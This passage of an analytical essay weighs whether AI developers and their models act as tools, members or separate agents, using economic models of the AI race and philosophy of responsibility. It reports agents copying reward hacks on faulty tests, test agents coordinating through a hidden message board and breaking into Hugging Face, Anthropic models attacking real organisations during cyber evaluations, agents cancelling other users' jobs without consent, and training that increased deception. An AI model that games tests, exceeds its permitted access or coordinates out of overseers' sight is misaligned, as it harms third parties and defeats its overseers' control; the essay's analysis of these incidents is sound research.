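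The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. By the measure above, only about 3.5% of groups showed statistically significant synergy, no more than chance would produce at the usual threshold. The effect became clear only when Riedl pooled the groups. How often groups found the target also didn't differ significantly across the three conditions, so acting more as a unit did not make groups noticeably better at reaching their goal. Synergy predicted success only in groups whose members also provided overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a shared aim.

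The experiment also can't show that a group has a goal of its own, because the rules gave every agent the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues would also require changing the game and checking whether the ten agents adapt as a single player would. Riedl doesn't claim that the groups think, and notes that synergy also arises in very simple systems. The study used a single task and models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

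### A habit that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also become alike without becoming a unit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, often labeled to show what an automatic check had accepted.

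When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw accepted work in which a teammate had cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Other results suggest that the agents shared a habit rather than a goal. Each agent had its own test to pass and could cheat without help. Recommendations of the trick by the original cheater in a team chat made no difference to how many others used it. The habit also depended heavily on what agents could see. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation but could no longer see teammates' work. The cheating rate was 70% if the first problem's record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent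 took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem, whereas a group with a goal of cheating would have found a way to continue.

The results still bear on whether models can be members. Pettit requires members to treat what the group says in its own name as binding, but these agents received conflicting messages, because a written rule prohibited the cheat while a label marked it as accepted. Most followed the label. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 82% still cheated when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record carried no label. Human employees likewise learn which rules their company enforces by watching what it rewards. But approval can't fully explain the cheating, because 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer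 had almost always rejected. They may have learned from it how to pass the test.

Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did in another study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Agents in OpenAI's security tests came closer to forming an organisation. They were supposed to work separately, but found a service they could use as a message board. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) draws on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them later took part in a break-in at another company. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, pausing it or vetoing it. Coordinators passed their work to successors,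 so projects outlasted the agents that started them. Some agents risked ending their own runs to gain information for the others. One agent promised to do this and then hesitated, but after another reminded it of the promise, it decided in its written reasoning to keep it.

This is much more than a habit, because agents held one another to commitments and put the group's needs ahead of their own tasks. Grinbaum calls the result "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The group's membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible as a body. The evidence also calls for caution, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents. If such a group did become an agent,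 it would not be part of the developer, even though it ran on the developer's computers, because no company procedure created it or gave it a role.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's influence over Claude

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was about how much a developer can do to its models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed the government to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in defence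 work.

A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good grounds to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's side had argued that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

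Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found the other designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. Neither ruling cancels the other, because they concern different laws.

The majority treated the developer and its model as closely connected. It accepted the fear that Claude would carry Anthropic's policies into the military's own systems. The reasoning Huamani quotes does not rely on Claude having aims of its own. This fits the instrument reading, with the complication that a tool can serve its maker against its user. It also fits the member reading, on which Claude's refusal of a task would be Anthropic's refusal, much as if the company had placed an employee inside the department. On the separate-agent reading,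 the government would also have to worry that even a fully cooperative Anthropic might be unable to promise what Claude would do.

The judges had to consider whether the department's fear was reasonable. They could do this without deciding whether Claude has goals or whether Anthropic had ever altered it in this way, so their decision is not evidence that any of these readings is true. But the case shows that a government may find it useful to predict a developer and its models as one system, at least where it expects the developer to shape what the models do.

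### Evidence that would favour each reading

The view that a model is a tool would gain support if people could specify what the model should produce and explain its failures without referring to any goal of its own. Its mistakes should then not consistently serve any goal. Replacing it with a rival's model of similar quality should change the company's speed and accuracy, but not its goals. A developer could test this by giving two models the same budget or release decisions to make and comparing the results.

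A model counts as a member only if its judgments affect what the company decides and the company's decisions affect what it does next, even when they go against its advice. The best evidence would be records of a model that objected through the proper channel, was overruled and then did the work properly. Claude's reports of the faulty test are weak evidence of membership, since a well-made tool might produce them too. A model that correctly applied a new company policy in situations its instructions didn't mention would be stronger evidence than those reports.

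The sign of a separate agent is an aim that stays the same across tasks, instructions and copies. If a developer blocked one way of achieving it, the model would look for another, even if that harmed the company. Concealment would be further evidence, since a malfunctioning tool would not be expected to hide its faults. Vaid's fresh-agent experiment suggests that the developer could check by removing the conversation, notes and shared records and seeing whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the aim is probably in the model itself; if not, the cause was more likely in the records, which the company can change.

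The results could differ by job. A developer might find that a model is only a tool when it translates code, works as a member of the company when it reviews releases, and pursues an aim of its own when it reports on tests that affect its training.

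## What each view predicts about the AI race

An analyst forecasting the AI race can treat the ecosystem as one agent with a goal, as several rivals with their own goals, or as a process in which it matters little who takes part. The choice matters only if the three models predict different outcomes. Economists have studied when this happens, because they often model a market of many people as one imaginary decision-maker.

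### Two firms that behave like one agent

The standard model of competition between a few firms comes from the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Suppose two AI firms sell the same service, and Firm 1 chooses its output q₁ while Firm 2 chooses q₂. Every unit costs the same to make, and the price equals that cost plus 12, minus the firms' total output. The margin on each unit is then 12 − q₁ − q₂, so Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

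1. Whatever firm 2 produces, firm 1 earns the most by producing half of 12 − q₂.
2. Firm 2 likewise does best by producing half of 12 − q₁.
3. Both conditions hold only if each firm produces 4. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

If each firm produced 3, the margin would be 6 and each would earn 18. But a firm that expected its rival to produce 3 could earn more by producing 4.5.

| Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Φ |
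| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 45 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 47.25 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 48 |

The last column shows the value of a function that neither firm has any interest in:

Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

If one firm changes its output while the other's stays the same, Φ changes by the same amount as that firm's profit. For example, when firm 1 moves from 3 to 4.5, its profit and Φ both rise by 2.25. Firms that each pursue their own profit therefore keep raising Φ, and Φ reaches its maximum of 48 where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. An observer could predict both outputs by imagining a single agent that wanted to make Φ as large as possible.

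Φ is called a potential function. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996 and called any game with such a function a "potential game". Players in a potential game can be in serious conflict. Lecture notes by Yildiz (2024), *Potential Games*, list the prisoner's dilemma as an example alongside Cournot's model.

The imaginary agent prefers outputs of 4 and 4 to 3 and 3, although both firms would be better off with 3 and 3. Φ equals the firms' joint profit plus q₁q₂, so it counts only half of the revenue the firms cost each other. Similarly, the agent that fitted the five polluting countries ignored most of the harm they did to one another.

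*What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) shows that an oligopoly behaves as if it were maximising a single "fictitious" objective function, Φ, but only when the game meets certain conditions. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if one agent were maximising social welfare. Cournot's model connects the two cases. With one firm, Φ is that firm's profit. As more firms enter, the outcome that maximises Φ gets closer to the one that is best for buyers and sellers together. Taken literally, this would mean that the industry becomes more benevolent as firms enter, even though each firm still cares only about its own profit.

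The single-agent model is still accurate for many changes. If firm 2 closes, both it and the rival-firm model predict that firm 1 will raise its output from 4 to 6. With five firms, each produces 2, and if one closes, the other four produce 2.4 each, replacing 80% of the lost output. So rivals filling most of the gap left by a developer isn't evidence for or against the ecosystem having a goal. As with the treaty between the polluting countries, the models' predictions differ if the two firms can sign an enforceable contract. The rival-firm model predicts that they would agree to produce 3 each, while the single-agent model predicts that they would still produce 4 each.

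### Why a market need not behave like any single agent

Some rivalries have no potential function. Suppose a leading developer and a follower each choose between two designs. The follower gains by copying the leader, while the leader gains by being different. The follower switches to match, the leader switches away, and after four moves both are back to their original designs. Each move benefited the developer that made it, so a potential function would have to be higher after the four moves than before them, which is impossible because the designs are the same.

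A group can also be inconsistent when its members don't interact. In the following example, two developers each have $24 million to spend on computing power and research labour, both priced in millions of dollars per unit.

| Prices | Developer A buys | Developer B buys | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing 2, labour 1 | 11 computing, 2 labour | 7 computing, 10 labour | 18 computing, 12 labour |
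| Computing 1, labour 2 | 10 computing, 7 labour | 2 computing, 11 labour | 12 computing, 18 labour |

Each developer's choices are consistent. At the second prices, A could still have afforded its first purchase, but at the first prices it could not have afforded its second, so A evidently prefers the second. B evidently prefers its first purchase, because it could have afforded its second at the first prices but could not have afforded its first at the second prices. Together they spend $48 million each time, when the other combination would have cost only $42 million at the same prices. The pair therefore reverses its choice between two combinations it could afford both times. An agent with stable preferences that always wanted more of both goods would never do this.

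The economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how far such inconsistency can go. They studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they already own. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that, within some range of prices, the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial curve, even if everyone in the market is perfectly rational. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains Debreu's stronger version. Three properties of an individual's excess demand carry over to the whole market:

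- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
- Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what they have.
- It depends only on relative prices.

No other property carries over from the individual consumers to the market. For any function with these three properties, one can construct a set of rational consumers whose combined excess demand matches it at all prices above a chosen positive minimum, however small. So the consumers' rationality gives no reason to expect the market to behave like a rational agent.

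The result shows only what can happen, not what usually does, and Kirman suggests that differences between people may make total demand better behaved. It also applies to consumers, whereas firms that maximise profit at prices they can't influence add up to a single profit-maximiser. AI developers fit those conditions less well, because their budgets depend on investors and the largest can affect the price of chips.

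Kirman's other objections apply even when a single agent fits the market's past choices. The agent may respond differently from the market to a new policy, especially one that affects some people more than others, such as a ban on exporting chips to one country. The agent may also prefer one situation to another when everyone it represents prefers the opposite, as in Cournot's model. A forecast based on this imaginary agent might therefore correctly predict what the industry will do but be useless for judging what anyone in it wants.

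Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that under most of the preferences economists use, one agent cannot have preferences of the same type as the people it represents. Suppose two investors with equal weight share a payoff and have fixed degrees of risk aversion, 0.2 and 0.8. By their formula, the pair's risk aversion is 0.5 when the payoff is 1 but only about 0.24 when it is 100. If the stakes grew, an observer who treated AI investors as one agent could wrongly conclude that the investors had become more reckless.

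### Anthropic's pause commitment

Whether rival players explain the AI race depends on how developers behave when they might lose their position by being cautious. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment on February 24, 2026.

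Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

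This conditional promise fits a player that watches its rivals, but one unlike Cournot's firms, which would break a limit of 3 even if they were certain that their rival would keep to it. If all the leading developers are as willing to reciprocate as Anthropic says it is, reliable information about one another might be enough to slow them down. If their incentives are closer to those of Cournot's firms, they would also need penalties for cheating. A model with only one agent can't represent this difference.

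Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a rival overtakes it while it is paused, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its policy in response to a forecast, whereas a thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. Someone who sees the race as a process can include such forecasts in the explanation, but the process then depends on participants that predict one another's behaviour.

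In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change other than rivalry: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible". A company without rivals might have revised its policy for the same reasons.

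OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the earlier policy within a few months of its publication. Anthropic takes credit for encouraging them, though this is hard to verify. The sequence at least shows that competing developers can copy one another's precautions as well as their shortcuts, which a simple account of a race to the bottom would miss.

### Claims that nobody can pause

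Others in industry and government make the same argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applying the argument to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

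Anthropic's board and Bessent's government have the power to order a pause, so "can't" here means that they expect pausing to be worse than continuing. Their statements are predictions about their rivals, and could be wrong. If American officials refuse to pause because they are sure China won't, and Chinese officials refuse because they are sure America won't, both predictions will appear correct even if each side would have paused if the other had.

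The statements are also weak evidence of what drives the speakers. A developer that wants to continue for commercial reasons benefits from saying that competition leaves it no choice. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of asking for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to prevent it, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Lobbying against a rule that would bind all the developers is stronger evidence of motive than refusing to pause alone, because the fear of falling behind doesn't explain it as easily. It is still inconclusive, since a developer might object to the rule's details or expect foreign rivals to escape it.

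### Cases of restraint

Developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that one company can pause, at least when the pause is partial and follows an embarrassing failure, but not that OpenAI could have stopped for long without losing its place in the race.

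In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were acceptably safe. A purely selfish company could also have restricted access, because a serious cyberattack just before a share sale would have been very expensive.

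Two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, provide an example in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. By December, both companies were more guarded. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to recent findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

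OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some publicity, but they did not announce a pause in their cryptography research. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked them to pause it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The episode shows that competitors can act together when they share an interest and a government is watching. It is weak evidence against an ecosystem-level goal of increasing capabilities, because restricting access to one discovery need not slow the next. Evidence against such a goal would have to come from restraint that makes developers give up some progress.

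### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

If the race continues no matter who takes part, rivals should fill the gap when a leading developer has to stop. The US government created such a gap on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

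These dates alone don't show whether rivals gained from the withdrawal. To find out, a researcher would need weekly figures for customers, prices and computing use at the main developers, and would have to check whether any customers who left Anthropic came back in July. The interval was only nineteen days, long enough for a customer to switch models but not for a rival to plan and train a new one in response. Anthropic's own research may also have continued during the withdrawal.

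OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which complicates the comparison further. If rivals gained little, that might be because the government was restraining them too, but all three models would have predicted a large gain. It would be more useful to measure how much of the gap rivals filled and how much it cost them. In Cournot's model, rivals expand only while it is profitable, whereas an ecosystem that pursued a goal through its members might get them to expand even at a loss.

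### Language models that compete for an audience

Developers' public behaviour has many causes, so experiments with AI models can help isolate one of them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, votes or attention also makes it more dishonest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

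For each item, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of twenty simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked messages about 1,024 new items for false claims and other problems.

| Model and measure | Before training | After training with text feedback | Share of contests won against the untrained model |
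| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 53.0% |
| Qwen, disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Llama, disinformation in social media posts | 7.78% | 5.53% | 52.4% |

Misbehaviour increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The exceptions were the two tests of Llama's social media posts for disinformation. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

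The headline percentages make the result look clearer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%. Some of the large relative increases also come from very few cases. A 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024.

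The results also depend on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by facts such as age and income instead of by biography, misbehaviour increased in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment supports one claim of the process view, that selection for success can produce deception nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that competition caused the deception. The two messages came from the same model, no rival changed its strategy in response, and the experiment included no comparison with a monopolist that wanted to please its customers. Any organisation that trained a model on approval might get the same result.

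El and Zou also found that a company can block some of this pressure. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they encountered no such restriction for sales or social media. So the effects of the same pressure can depend on what each developer permits.

### When every user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) directly compared one agent with several by giving the same tasks either to a single coordinator that served every user or to a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different aims but shared a limited resource, and useful compromises were possible. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models.

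In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs that was too small for all of them. In the second, programmers tried to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
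| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

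An observer who treated these teams as one competent agent would have expected far better results than they achieved. Treating them as shrewd rivals would not have worked well either, because many of the losses benefited nobody. As the groups sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The personal assistants often placed an order before reading a message about it. When the researchers blocked orders until an agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

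Bad collective results in the AI race therefore may not all come from conflicting interests. Two developers might fail to coordinate on a safety measure because neither took responsibility for proposing it. In that case, making someone responsible for proposing it would help more than changing the developers' incentives.

The experiment also suggests that it matters who takes part. Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. All the agents faced the same pressure on the shared budget, so their conduct depended on the model as well as the situation. Yet teams of every model tested did worse than a coordinator at honouring users' requests, which suggests that some results depend mainly on how the participants are organised.

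Better organisation removed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. In the shared-budget setting, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator when an extra agent directed the others and ranked jobs by value, but the largest teams did not. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator did not receive this extra guidance, so the results don't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

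Unlike companies, the agents could not raise money, hire a rival's staff or go bankrupt. AI judges decided whether an agent had consent, and the researchers had not checked those judges against human judgment. The study is good evidence that a group of capable agents can fall well short of acting as a single agent, but it can't show how far short AI developers fall.

### Observations that would separate the three models

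Much of the evidence people cite to show that the AI race has goals of its own fits all three models. The first two rows of the table give examples, and the other rows describe evidence that would help to choose between the models.

| Observation | One agent seeking greater capabilities | Rival players | Process that doesn't depend on who takes part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals win the customers of a developer that closes | Expected | Expected | Expected |
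| A developer loosens its safety policy and cites its rivals | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Developers get a verified, enforceable limit that benefits them all | They look for ways round it, even at their own expense | They comply | They comply, but any developer outside the limit takes over |
| More cautious people take control of a leading developer | The pace of the race hardly changes | That developer slows down, and rivals respond as their interests require | The developer returns to its old behaviour or loses its position |
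| A developer gives its best methods to rivals and loses money by it | Expected if progress speeds up | Unexpected | Unexpected |

The documented conduct gives no reason to prefer the first model. Anthropic's conditional promise, OpenAI's caution before a share sale and the joint statement on cryptography are all consistent with organisations pursuing their own interests and values. None required a developer to sacrifice itself for faster progress elsewhere. Nobody has yet specified a single-agent model of the AI race precisely enough to apply the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

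It is harder to tell whether the race is better described as rival players or as a process, because the process consists of what the players do. A researcher could compare different developers in the same position, such as a close second place, and the same developer before and after it gained or lost a lead. If developers in the same position made similar safety decisions whoever ran them, a forecaster could ignore each developer's values and concentrate on the state of the race. Large, lasting differences in those decisions would mean that it matters who runs each developer.

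## Who is responsible when no individual decided

When an AI developer causes harm, people usually look for an individual who chose to cause it or should have prevented it. Organisations sometimes cause harm without any such individual, and philosophers disagree about whether the organisation can itself be to blame in those cases.

### The sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise

In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left a Belgian port with its bow doors open, and almost two hundred people died when it sank. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, an officer assumed he had closed them, and the bridge had no light to show the captain that they were open. An inquiry found the ferry company careless at every level. Yet, as List recounts, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. The courts focused on individuals and did not treat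 the company itself as capable of bearing responsibility.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap. In his definition, a gap exists when three things are true:

1. A "merely minimal agent", which can act but can't bear responsibility, does something.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. If a normal human being had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

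When a storm sinks a ferry, there is no gap in responsibility, because a storm is not an agent. There is also no gap when an accident happens that no careful person could have avoided, because a person who caused it would not be to blame.

If the ferry company could bear responsibility, it was more than a minimal agent, and blaming it would close the responsibility gap. But wanting someone to blame is not evidence that the company is fit to be blamed. List points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for its damage just because no human is.

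It is also possible that no blame is missing. The idea of a shortfall assumes that the total blame should match the harm. If several people were each slightly careless, their slight blame may be all there is, however terrible the result. The ferry case is stronger than this objection suggests, because the company's procedures were at fault as well as its employees. If the company had checked the doors properly, one man sleeping through his shift would not have led to disaster.

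### Who is fit to be held responsible

List requires a responsible agent to have judgment, information and control. These requirements build on three conditions he had set earlier with Pettit: the agent faces a morally significant choice, can judge it, and controls which option it takes. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) explains that judging involves being able to pick out the features that make the situation a moral one and understanding that the options differ morally.

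Laukyte gives the example of an agent that has to divide a resource among people who all want it. If the agent considers who would suffer without the resource, who deserves it and what would be fair, its behaviour is evidence that it can judge, whether or not it has a conscious mind. The condition on information, which List added later, matters in AI tests, where developers often tell models things that aren't true.

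A company can meet all these conditions. Its ethics committee may judge its plans, and its managers may act on the committee's verdicts. It can also have control, though this looks harder because individual people carry out everything it does. For example, a ferry company that requires two people to confirm that the doors are shut controls whether its ferries sail with open doors, whoever those two people are.

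Individuals can share responsibility for what a company or an AI system does. List thinks they do so only to the extent that they played one of these roles:

| Role | In a company | For an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enacting | A manager or official who knowingly and willingly carries out the act | A knowing and willing operator |
| Authorising | A director, owner or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
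| Designing | A founder or policy maker who shaped the organisation | A manufacturer or software designer |

A clerk who unknowingly passes on a fatal order helps cause the harm without playing any of these roles. Even if people in all three roles act carefully, the company or system may still do harm.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

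An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

| Model | What it did | What bears on its responsibility |
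| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | It had been unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then argued that it was in a simulation |
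| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 came close to meeting the condition on judgment. Early in the test, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But List also requires a responsible agent to respond appropriately to its judgments. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged possible harm but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly by the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

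People who talk themselves into a convenient belief are still to blame for what they do, so this failure does not prove that Mythos 5 lacked the capacity to judge. Opus 4.7 showed some evidence of this capacity, because it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence, since it continued in most reruns. The strongest excuse for all four models is that Anthropic had given them false information. Opus 4.6 may also have lacked control. The models therefore don't clearly meet the conditions for responsibility, whether they are seen as tools, members of the company or separate agents.

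Nobody at either company decided to break into anything. Anthropic's accounts name no employees, but they show what part different people played. The staff who started the tests did not know about the open connection, so they did not knowingly carry out a break-in. Whoever approved testing without the usual safeguards authorised a risk. Others designed the tests without checking the connection or telling Claude which systems it was allowed to attack.

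Anthropic as a company meets the conditions better than the models do. It chose to run dangerous tests, its safety policies show that it can judge such choices, and it controlled several of the precautions that were missing. By its own account, checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year. In that effort, it overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. Both the reassignment and the omission were decisions of the company.

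Blaming Anthropic narrows the gap but may not close it. The company is to blame for poor supervision, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately breaking into someone's systems, so there could be a remaining wrong that nobody is to blame for. But when a careless owner lets a dog escape and it bites a child, people blame the owner for the escape and don't look for someone to blame for the bite as they would if a person had attacked the child. List accepts that Himmelreich's definition of a gap also covers harm by animals, and that some gaps are less worrying than others. Until there is better evidence that models can bear responsibility, the company's carelessness is probably the only thing to blame anyone for.

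### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. The two companies' cases differ in ways that affect who is to blame.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the models reached the internet | Through a connection left open by mistake | By exploiting unknown flaws in software that OpenAI hosted |
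| Warning signs that staff noticed beforehand | None reported | One team saw some in late May |
| Who first detected the break-in | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face |

The warning signs matter most. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected software, but those leading the response did not know about the message board or its implications. OpenAI restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new message board and were inside Hugging Face's systems.

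Some people at OpenAI knew in June that its agents were communicating, but the information had not reached those who decided whether the tests should continue, so it is hard to say whether the company "knew". List's condition on information requires only reasonable access. One team could have told another, so the company had less excuse than the leaders who made the decision in July. As on the ferry, the organisation failed where each person relied on someone else. The responsibility falls mainly on the design role. OpenAI's response is consistent with this, as it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

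OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

A commentator's blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, argues that OpenAI had a further warning. In May, researchers from OpenAI and other institutions published a paper on the test. They reported that GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. This result made it foreseeable that models would stray from the task. It is weaker evidence that anyone should have expected an attack on another company, which is a much larger departure.

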